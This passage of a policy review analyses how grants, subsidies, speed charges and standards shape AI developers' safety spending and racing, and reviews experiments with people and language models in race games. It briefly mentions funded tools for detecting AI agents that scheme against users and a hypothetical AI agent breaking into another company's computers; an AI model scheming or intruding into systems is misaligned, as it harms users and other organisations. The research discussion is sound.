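- A **fixed grant** pays for a set amount of shared safety research, whatever the developers spend themselves.
- A **matching subsidy** pays part of the cost of each unit of a developer's safety spending.
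- **Cheaper compute** lowers the price of the computing power that developers use for both safety and capability work.
- A **speed payment** rewards each unit of restraint, or takes the form of a charge on each unit of speed.

### Grants and matching subsidies

In the small provision game, each of three developers has a payoff of 10 ln S − s, where S is total research and s is its own spending. Together they spend 10, a third of the joint optimum. Suppose a foundation pays for 5 units of research that all three can use. Each developer still wants a total of 10, so the three cut their combined spending from 10 to 5. Cutting contributions because someone else has paid is called crowding out. The foundation's spending leaves total research at 10 and frees 5 for the developers to spend on something else.

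A grant of 15 does better because developers can't cut their spending below zero. Research rises to 15, but the first 10 units of the grant only replace what the developers would have paid for.

A matching subsidy changes the price of the next unit. If a funder pays two thirds of the cost, each unit costs the developer only a third:

10/S = 1/3, so S = 30.

| Payment | Total research | Paid by the funder | Paid by developers |
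|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Grant of 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Grant of 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Grant of 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Two-thirds matching subsidy | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Complete crowding out happens only under particular conditions. In the budget game, each of the three developers has 40, and its payoff is what it keeps multiplied by total research. Together they fund 30 units of research. An outside grant of 12 raises the total to 33, because the grant makes the developers richer and they spend part of the gain on research. But if the government raises the 12 by taxing each developer 4, the total stays at 30, because the tax only takes money the developers would have contributed anyway.

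A subsidy can't crowd out private spending if developers were spending nothing. In an earlier example, a method for catching deceptive models cost 12 and was worth 10 to each developer, so none would pay for it. Offering 3 to any developer that takes on the project lowers its cost to 9, and a developer then builds the whole method. If the method had cost 8, the same subsidy might have gone to a developer that would have built it anyway.

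A matching subsidy has a different weakness because it gives developers a reason to label more of their work as safety. A developer that relabelled 30 units of ordinary engineering would collect 20 in subsidy without doing any extra research.

Who gets the subsidy also matters. In the earlier weakest-link example, developers A, B and C wanted safety levels of 10, 8 and 6, and the lowest spender set the level for everyone. Subsidising A would achieve nothing. Paying a quarter of C's costs would make C willing to spend 8, which is the best level for the group, and would cost the funder only 2. But this rewards the developer that cares least about safety, and gives the others a reason to look less willing to spend than they are.

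### Charging for speed

In the shared hazard game, each developer's payoff is 6y − Y²/2, where y is its own speed and Y is the total. Either a charge of 4 per unit of speed or a payment of 4 per unit of restraint lowers total speed from 6 to the joint optimum of 2. The charge raises 8. If the government returns this money in equal shares, each developer gets a payoff of 2 instead of −6. The payment would cost the government 40 if it measured restraint from a speed of 4 each, or 16 if it measured from 2 each, the speed developers would choose without a subsidy or charge. A charge of 4 also happens to lower total use in the divided resource game from 9 to the best level of 6.

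In a race for a large market, the charge would have to be very large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* doesn't calculate it, but its formulas imply a figure. At the common rule's pace, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by 2.75%, while the extra hazard that the developer counts lowers it by only about 0.08%. To remove the incentive to arrive earlier, a charge would have to take about 2.7% of the expected payoff for each month gained, or more than $13 billion a month for a company whose expected payoff is $500 billion.

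*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Han and colleagues that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. The paper also cites a model by Stafford and Trager in which the incentive comes from a rival. The leader shares some of its technology with a laggard in exchange for the laggard leaving the race, which is worthwhile for the leader if the two are not too close in capability.

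### When safer methods lead to faster development

A grant for safety research can also change how fast developers go. Suppose the research halves the harm from any given total speed, from Y²/2 to Y²/4. If speeds stayed the same, the harm to each developer would fall from 18 to 9. But one more unit of speed now adds only Y/2 to the harm that a developer suffers, so each speeds up until

6 − Y/2 = 0, so Y = 12.

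Speed doubles, the harm to each developer rises to 36, and each developer's payoff falls from −6 to −12. This is offsetting, in which players take more risk because each risky act has become safer.

The effect is this extreme because the game assumes that harm grows with the square of speed. The harm from one more unit of speed therefore rises in proportion to speed, so halving the harm at any given speed lets developers go twice as fast before one more unit does as much harm as it did before. If harm grew with the fifth power of speed, the same halving would make developers go only 19% faster. The harm they suffered would still rise by 19%, but the extra revenue would more than make up for it.

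A limit on speed prevents offsetting. If no developer could go faster than 2, halving the harm would leave total speed at 6, and the harm to each would fall to 9 as intended. Under the charge of 4, the research raises speed from 2 to 4, the new joint optimum, and doubles each payoff from 2 to 4 if the government returns the money. So research that makes the developers worse off in an unrestricted race makes them better off once a limit or charge restrains speed.

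Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a race model with Robert Trager, makes a similar point about limits. A safety breakthrough reduces risk when companies already go as fast as the technology allows, because they can't respond by speeding up. Companies that have been holding back out of caution can speed up, and competition may then wipe out the whole benefit. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care least about safety.

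The group also thinks offsetting usually reduces the benefits of safety technology but doesn't eliminate them, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. In its model, a breakthrough can increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and the group considers such an increase highly unlikely in practice. The quadratic example is best read as a warning about what can happen.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a smaller offsetting effect. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, developers raise the share of computing power that they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept to the same pace. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the chance to 44%, compared with 32% at the old pace. Across the cases in the paper, the faster race cancels 26%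 to 34% of the safety gain.

The response is fairly weak because better safety research barely changes the trade-off for a developer that is already racing. A 10% improvement lowers the value of a month of delay by only 2% at the racing pace, compared with 33% at the common rule's much slower pace.

Less productive safety research does not slow the race either. If it were a quarter less productive, delay would add so little safety that developers would race at the maximum speed the model allows, with an 89% chance of catastrophe. Offsetting is therefore a poor argument for withholding money from safety research.

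Developers also race faster under the paper's rule that raises every safety share to 25%. They use all of the remaining 75% of their computing power for capability research, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. A matching subsidy large enough to produce the same safety share would presumably lead to a similar race. If a common rule also limited research speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

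### The price of computing power

Computing power is harder to subsidise safely because developers can use it for either purpose. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy it and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its performance is

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β,

and its odds of not causing a disaster are

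s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^θ.

Here α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose cheaper compute leads a developer to use c times as much for both purposes. Its performance rises by a factor of c^β, which lowers the odds of safety by a factor of c^(θβ). The extra safety work raises them by c^α. Overall, the odds change by a factor of

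c^(α − θβ).

Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the derivation and the conclusion both match the version given here.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each of two developers has 9-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster. The table shows what happens if both use four times as much computing power for each purpose.

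| θ | New odds for each developer | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 67% |

The example holds the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues found the same condition when developers could choose the split, but they checked it by solving many numerical cases rather than proving it.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms, but in Jensen and colleagues' model it depends on the technology. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low, or even negative, for products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe. It could be high for systems that become harder to control as they become more capable. They note that there is far less research on how computing power affects safety than on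 how it affects performance, so nobody can say with much confidence which side of the threshold frontier AI is on.

### Subsidising one developer

A funder could also offer cheaper compute to only one developer. When Jensen and colleagues lower one developer's price and hold its rival's fixed, safety falls at first, unless θ is low. But with a large enough subsidy, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%.

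A developer with a very large lead gains little from extending it. If two developers are equally capable, one that improves its performance by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 52.4%. If it is already 99 times as capable as its rival, the same improvement raises its chance from 99% to about 99.1%. Since more speed would gain it almost nothing, it uses its cheap computing power for safety, which protects a prize it is already almost certain to win.

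This result assumes a fixed prize. If a developer also valued better AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, it might keep pushing for performance after its rivals had given up. The subsidy would also create the kind of dominant company that people worried about consolidation want to avoid.

With moderate subsidies, the best choice of recipient depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues consider a subsidy that halves the price of compute when one developer is twice as productive as its rival at improving performance. If safety becomes moderately harder, it is best to subsidise the more productive developer, because a bigger lead relieves some of the competitive pressure on it. If safety becomes much harder, it is best to subsidise neither. If safety becomes only slightly harder, subsidising the more productive developer can backfire, because the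 weaker one cuts corners on safety to keep up.

Helping the more careful developer is not always right either. Suppose one developer thinks safety is difficult and its rival thinks it is trivially easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the worried developer is better when the two disagree enough, but often makes matters worse when they disagree only a little. The advice can also change if the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. In many of these cases, it is safer to subsidise the less careful developer, because it would take many more extra risks to catch up if it fell behind than a careful one would.

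A funder could avoid some of this guesswork by attaching conditions to the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers commit to a level of safety in return for a discount on compute. These commitments would make the discount more like a matching subsidy.

### Subsidies, audits and minimum standards

Tsoy compares subsidies with audits and fines in the model of a provider that supplies a language model to competing firms. All three increase safety investment. Subsidies also raise the companies' profits but require government funding. Audits and fines don't require this funding, but they reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market if the rules are strict. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

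Crowding out occurs in this model too. Each firm aims for a certain total amount of safety training and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If a firm wants 100 units and the provider supplies 40, the firm adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 70, the firm cuts its own training to 30. The total rises only if the subsidy goes to the firms or if the provider already supplies everything they want. A subsidy to the provider can still help when firms would gain from jointly paying the provider to do more. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the subsidy's cost by taxing the companies.

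Minimum standards can have a similar problem. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each receives half the product's final safety level as revenue and pays the square of the safety that it adds. Their formulas then give these results:

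| Policy | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimums of 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subsidy for half of the specialist's cost | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

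In the second row, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the law will make the specialist reach 0.4 without its help. The specialist complies because it would earn nothing if it walked away. The product meets the legal minimum but is less safe than it was with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their simplest model, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak standard of this kind makes the product less safe.

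Standards for both companies remove this option. They can also make both better off, because each company wants the other to invest more but has no other way to make it do so. The subsidy in the last row also avoids the problem, because it makes safety cheaper for the specialist without guaranteeing any particular level, so the developer has no reason to cut its own contribution.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards do not backfire. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler treatment of costs. Their model also does not directly include competition between specialists. In both models, a standard for both companies improves safety, but neither model has been tested against real regulation.

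### Who pays for safety research now

Several governments, companies and foundations already fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, an international fund that started in July 2025 with over £15 million and later grew to £27 million. Its backers include several governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. The first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications. The institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

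The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates from October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors paid for it. The forum took over managing the fund after the original administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. According to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the latest projects include tools for detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and tests of whether agents could help cause large-scale harm.

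Other money comes from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026) and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, which runs part of the Alignment Project. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for the company's model-training service.

| Fund | Amounts and terms | Kind of payment |
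|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | £50,000 to £1 million per project, with computing credits available | Fixed grant |
| Canadian projects (CIFAR) | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing resources | Fixed grant |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Over $10 million in total; over $5 million to 11 recipients in the round announced in December 2025 | Fixed grant, partly from developers |
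| 2025 call (Open Philanthropy) | About $40 million planned over five months, for anything from computing credits to new organisations | Fixed grant |
| 2026 call (Schmidt Sciences) | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above, for one to three years | Fixed grant |
| Open-weight model research (Thinking Machines Lab) | Up to $50,000 in credits | Fixed grant, paid in computing power |

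All six are fixed grants. The computing credits differ from the cheaper compute in Jensen and colleagues' model because they go to researchers for safety projects, not to developers that could use them to race. None of these funds matches a developer's own safety spending or rewards a developer for going slower.

The British government also plans to spend more directly. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, citing Channel NewsAsia, reports an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The largest part of the package is for biosafety, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The package is also fixed funding for a public good, but much of it pays for protection against misuse rather than research into making AI models safe.

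It is harder to establish whether these grants crowd out developers' own research. The announcements of the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund list the recipients but don't compare what developers spent on similar work before and after. OpenAI's £5.6 million could be extra money for safety, or it could replace research the company would otherwise have done itself. The number of applications suggests that many outside researchers lacked funding, which makes complete crowding out less likely, but it isn't evidence about developers' budgets.

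Crowding out should be least likely for work that developers would not have paid for. One Alignment Project grant supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, work that would probably bring a developer little commercial return. Another supports researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of AI training more predictable and will also test whether their method makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers may have had their own reasons to fund it, and a faster race could offset some of the safety benefit.

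## Whether people, AI models and developers behave as the models predict

Most of the models covered so far assume that players work out what is best for themselves and do it. Economists can test this by paying people to play the games, and researchers have recently also had AI models play some of them. Developers are harder to test because nobody can assign them to different games and compare the results.

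### Giving and doing harm

A provision game and a shared hazard can offer the same payoffs, and self-interested players should then behave the same way in both. Andreoni (1994) tested this prediction on 80 economics students in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, a working paper published the following year.

The students played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In each round, a student divided 60 tokens between a private investment, which paid the student 1 cent per token, and a group investment, which paid all five members half a cent each per token. Each student earned 60 cents if everyone put all their tokens in the private investment and $1.50 if everyone put them all in the group investment. But whatever the others did, a student gained half a cent by moving a token from the group investment to the private one.

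Half of the students read that tokens they put in the group investment would benefit the other members. The rest read that each token they put in the private investment would cost each of the other members half a cent. The second group also received an automatic 120 cents a round, which made the payoffs in the two versions identical.

| | Instructions describe a benefit to others | Instructions describe a harm to others |
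|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the group investment, all rounds | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Tokens in the group investment, last round | 20.9% | 1.0% |
| Students who put nothing in it, all rounds | 34.5% | 63.5% |
| Students who put nothing in it, last round | 42.5% | 90% |

In a quiz afterwards, only one student failed to identify which choices paid best, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing good more than they enjoy avoiding harm.

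He designed the experiment to explain why people usually give more to public goods than self-interest predicts, while experiments in which players harm one another tend to end near the Nash equilibrium. In Charles Plott's 1983 market experiment, every trade harmed all the traders, but they largely ignored the harm and were trading at the equilibrium within two or three periods. In other experiments, people ran down a common resource quickly, often faster than the equilibrium predicts. Plott's market resembles the developers' situation more closely than a group investment does, because developers also create risk as a side effect of ordinary business.

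A much larger experiment found a smaller difference between giving and taking. Isler and colleagues had 3,653 people play once in groups of four. Some could give up to 10 tokens to a project, and others could take up to 10 tokens out of one. With no time limit, people who could give gave 65.8% of their tokens, and people who could take left 61.2% of the tokens available to them. With time limits, the gap was 7.1 percentage points in one study and 4.2 in another.

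The evidence is mixed on whether the gap shrinks when people have more time to decide. The gap was largest, at 13.5 points, for decisions made within five seconds, and too small to distinguish from zero for those that took more than ten. Making people wait ten seconds almost eliminated the gap in the second study but had no such effect in the first. Andreoni's students had ten rounds to think, and the gap between his two groups was about 20 points in both the first round and the last. If more time does shrink the gap, the description might matter little to developers, who take longer than ten seconds to plan a training run.

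*Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, a follow-up to Andreoni's almost identically titled paper, found that describing a harm had the strongest effect on people with individualistic values and little effect on those with cooperative values. The direction of the effect isn't settled, because in a 1986 experiment by Brewer and Kramer, people left more in a common resource than they gave to an equivalent public good.

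The equilibrium predicts poorly how much people give in these games, though it does better when the choice looks like a business decision that happens to hurt others. This difference is weak grounds for concluding that developers will neglect shared risk more than shared research just because risk harms others and research benefits them.

### Avoiding a shared loss

The collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate policy, comes closer to the danger of an AI catastrophe. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund, and everyone then sees what the others contributed. If the fund reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p.

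*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when p was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. The result at 10% is not a failure to cooperate, because the group does better by taking the risk. Players who each pay an equal share of 20 keep 20, while players who all pay nothing keep 36 on average.

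At a 90% risk of loss, players who pay nothing keep only 4 on average, so each would gain 16 from a successful agreement to pay equal shares. Half of the groups still failed. This is consistent with the theory, because the game has two kinds of equilibrium at that risk. A player does best by paying its 20 if the others will pay just enough for that to reach the target, but paying is a waste if the others will pay nothing. As in an assurance game, players need some confidence that the others will pay, as well as a fear of losing their money.

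In the experiment, greater danger made people more careful, which partly supports the self-interest view. But the players, unlike developers, know exactly how much is enough to prevent the disaster and see what everyone else has paid. They also have no market to win, although within any group the player who pays less always expects to end up with more. The experiment therefore tests how people handle a shared loss, but not what they would do if caution also meant losing the lead.

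### A race in which each player risks only its own payoff

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a contest between pairs of people recruited online. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

| | Payoff if the rival plays Safe | Payoff if the rival plays Unsafe | Progress |
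|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players did not know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, but a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

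One player's unsafe choices never endangered the other, so the experiment tests the contest view but cannot test the commons view.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task would play Unsafe more often. The results from the 338 people in the analysis supported neither prediction. The result at 90% also contradicts the researchers' model of how strategies spread by imitation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed that model and found that its main version predicts 98% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% at 90%.

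The rules may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts exactly nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 59, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from the split prize. A single Unsafe choice puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The player then earns 110.4, but has a 10% chance of losing it all at the higher maximum risk, so the expected payoff is about 99. At the lower maximum risk, it is 103. A little unsafe play therefore greatly increases the expected payoff against a rival who doesn't respond. Few real markets give everything to a company that is slightly ahead on a particular day.

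### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. Its clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their rival. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made Unsafe play less likely, though this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But by the same estimates, if a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead made Unsafe play slightly more likely.

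Players may also have chosen Unsafe for reasons other than fear of losing. Setbacks affected only winners and players who tied, so someone with no hope of catching up could play Unsafe without any risk and earn 1.4 more each round. A lagging AI developer isn't protected in this way, because it can cause a disaster without winning the market.

The study also had no version without a rival, so it can't measure how much the contest adds to unsafe behaviour. Four versions of the game would better separate the contest and commons views. Half of the pairs would compete for a prize, and the other half would earn the same average amount without competing. Within each half, a setback would cost only the player who caused it in some pairs and both players in the others. Comparing unsafe behaviour with and without the prize would measure the effect of the contest, and comparing it between private and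 shared setbacks would measure the effect of the hazard externality.

### AI models in the race

Pham and colleagues put language models in the same race and compared them with the people in the original experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for seven AI models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

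People and AI models can have similar averages but behave differently. People showed all eleven patterns of play found in the data, while most of the models showed only a few. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People's choices changed much less with risk.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but their choices alone don't prove that they understand the game.

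Telling a model that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An experimenter can therefore make the same model play as a reckless company or a careful one by changing a sentence of the prompt. Among people, willingness to take risks in the separate task had almost no relationship with how they played.

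Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. One model played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and another 84%, 87% and 84%. These results are weak evidence about whether more developers make a race more dangerous, partly because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

### AI models facing a shared loss

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in the collective-risk game. In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed close to the equal share of 20 whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, so that contributing protected nothing. Several could identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but this hardly affected what they did.

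Success rates varied more between groups than payments did. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies reached the target in every game. Groups of Qwen3-235B copies reached it in only 2% of games, because nearly all the copies paid their share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. If players pay only the exact amount needed, the group misses the target when even one of them stops early. Groups of one Qwen copy and five Gemini copies reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

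When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own cash payoff mattered, its average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. The original prompt had not specified the player's goal, so the model's higher payments may have come from the goal it assumed.

The same study simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that paid least relative to its partners tended to take over, because a player who pays less than its partners always earns more than they do. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, the model that paid an exact equal share did best at moderate and high risk. Investors who judge a handful of AI developers mainly against one another could similarly reward the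 least careful one, even when its behaviour makes the whole industry worse off. This is conjecture, since the simulation did not include investors.

Neither study shows how a company would behave. A model's payoff in these games is a number in a prompt, while a developer has investors, employees, customers and lawyers who want different things and can change its plans. The models also mostly played against copies of themselves, which makes cooperation easier in a way that rival companies can't rely on. The three studies also aren't fully independent, because The Anh Han is an author of all of them. They are most useful as a warning to researchers who want to simulate an AI race with AI models.

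### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that other industry leaders, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI.

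Such statements are consistent with the commons view, since each developer says it wants the others to slow down and is willing to slow down with them, but they are weak evidence that it would do so. In the shared hazard game described earlier, slowing to the joint optimum raises each developer's payoff from −6 to 2. If two developers keep to that pace and the third does whatever is best for itself, the third gets 10. A developer therefore gains from an agreement whether or not it intends to keep it, and would publicly support one in either case.

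The contest view also predicts support for an equal delay, because if every developer delays by the same amount, their odds of winning stay the same and they all face less danger. A developer that expected to lose ground might object, but outsiders would need to know who was really ahead to notice the pattern.

The self-interest view makes the more distinctive prediction that a developer will slow down without waiting for others if the danger to itself is great enough. Calling for joint action suggests that a chief executive thinks the danger is not that great, or that the company's restraint would do little good by itself. A company could also slow down alone and still ask others to follow.

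Critics explain developers' support for limits differently. They argue that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits from new competitors, so a developer with no fear of catastrophe might still support it. The details of the rule a developer supports would be better evidence of its motives than its support for limits in general. A company that favours strict limits on its own next model is harder to suspect of protecting its profits than one that favours expensive licences for newcomers.

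The scientists' letter has the same ambiguity. It asks a government to support tools for checking how fast developers are going. This fits the provision view because the tools would be a public good, but it also fits the commons view because their purpose is to limit speed. The signatories are individuals who would share in a disaster but not necessarily in the profits from going faster, so their opinions are evidence about the danger, and only indirectly about how companies will behave.

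### An agreement that leaves speed alone

Six companies went beyond statements on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for them to monitor their models' alignment and their capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to accept the auditing and oversight described earlier. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

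On the contest view, the accord doesn't limit speed because developers will accept extra checks that leave them free to race, but will avoid promises that could make them lose the lead. In the paper's model, if the accord led every developer to double its safety research from 5% to 10% of computing power, the developers would also raise their capability research from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%.

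But a company that sincerely wanted a joint speed limit might have left it out on its lawyers' advice, since even the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

The accord also fits the provision and self-interest views, because common standards can be useful to all the signatories and each may want good internal controls for its own protection. If the companies would have introduced the same controls anyway, the accord had no effect on them. To find out, outsiders would have to compare each company's controls before and after it signed, which is difficult if the audit results stay private.

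### How to read a pause

Stopping a training run is more expensive than signing a document, so it should be better evidence that a developer cares about the danger to everyone, but much depends on what prompted it. A developer that stops training after its AI agent breaks into another company's computers may be worried about that danger, or about lawsuits, lost customers and regulatory action.

In an example with invented numbers, training is worth 10 a month to the developer and carries a 10% monthly chance of another accident. If that accident would cost the developer 150, its expected loss is 15 a month, so it gains by pausing. If the accident would cost the developer only 60 but everyone else 1,000, its own expected loss is 6 a month, so a purely self-interested developer keeps training. A pause is therefore consistent with pure self-interest if the developer's own losses would be large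 enough.

Rivals' reactions to an accident would be more informative than those of the developer that had it. If all developers use similar methods, an accident at one is a warning about the others' systems too. A rival that stopped work after hearing about the accident would be responding to the danger itself, since it would have no lawsuit or angry customers to deal with. But it might only want to avoid an accident of its own, so stopping would not prove that it cared about anyone else.

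Outsiders also have to know which activities a developer has stopped, which is hard when its internal capabilities are private. A developer that delays a release but keeps training reduces the danger from public use while continuing to race. It could also stop training but keep selling its current models, which might cost it little for several months.

### Pausing only with a lead

A developer could make its promise to pause a dangerous project conditional on being far enough ahead of its rivals. Such a policy looks consistent with the contest view, because a developer with a big lead risks less by waiting. The table applies the contest formula from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to a developer with two rivals that are level with each other.

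| Lead over the two rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Expected payoff lost through a month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 55% | 2.1% |
| 2 years | 75% | 1.3% |
| 3 years | 88% | 0.6% |

*The prize is worth three times an ordinary business. The losses leave out the effect of profits arriving later.*

A developer with a lead loses less by waiting, but a year's lead makes little difference in this model. A developer only slightly ahead still has a lot to lose to its rivals. If competition were the only reason for such a condition, a company that meant to use it would need a lead much longer than the paper's entire 18-month race.

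The commons view can explain the same promise without assuming a prize. If the danger depends on the most capable firm, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind doesn't reduce the danger by pausing, and a leader with a close rival reduces it only until the rival catches up. A developer that cared only about preventing a catastrophe might therefore also make its pause depend on its lead. The two motives would lead to different choices if rivals offered to pause too. A developer worried about the shared danger should accept, even if it was behind, but one determined to overtake the leader might refuse.

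| Conduct | Provision view | Commons view | Contest view | Self-interest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling for everyone to slow down | Fits if shared research needs time to catch up | Fits | Fits, since equal delays leave the odds unchanged | Fits if acting alone would not be worthwhile |
| Agreeing to controls but not to a speed limit | Fits if common standards help everyone | Fits, since each hopes the others will be careful | Fits | Fits if the controls pay for themselves |
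| Pausing after its own accident | No clear prediction | Fits if the developer's own losses are large | Fits if the pause costs little ground | Fits |
| Promising to pause only with a lead | No clear prediction | Fits if only the leader creates danger | Fits | Fits if pausing from behind would not make the developer safer |

### Testing the views with safety budgets

The provision view is a claim about spending, so data on safety budgets might test it more directly. The research shares in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can't serve as that data, because they are assumptions for a scenario and aren't based on any company's accounts.

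Better figures would improve the model's estimates but would not test its main conclusion, because the paper attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces can't explain. The table shows the model's results when it starts from a different amount of capability research.

| Computing power assumed to go to capability research | Contest sensitivity needed to explain it | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Part of the extra risk removed by ending the contest first |
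|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.061 | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 75% | 91% |
| 75% | 0.082 | 79% | 92% |

*"Extra risk" is the gap between the race and a common rule.*

The contest is the main cause in every row. Knowing the real amount of capability research would not be enough to tell why the contest mattered. The same speed could come from a prize worth a large share of the industry's value in a contest where a head start helps a little, or from a prize worth half that share in a contest twice as sensitive to a lead. A more independent test would measure how much a month's head start has been worth, for example by tracking customers after one developer released a capability before its rivals. Customers of current products might still be a poor guide to a contest for much more powerful AI.

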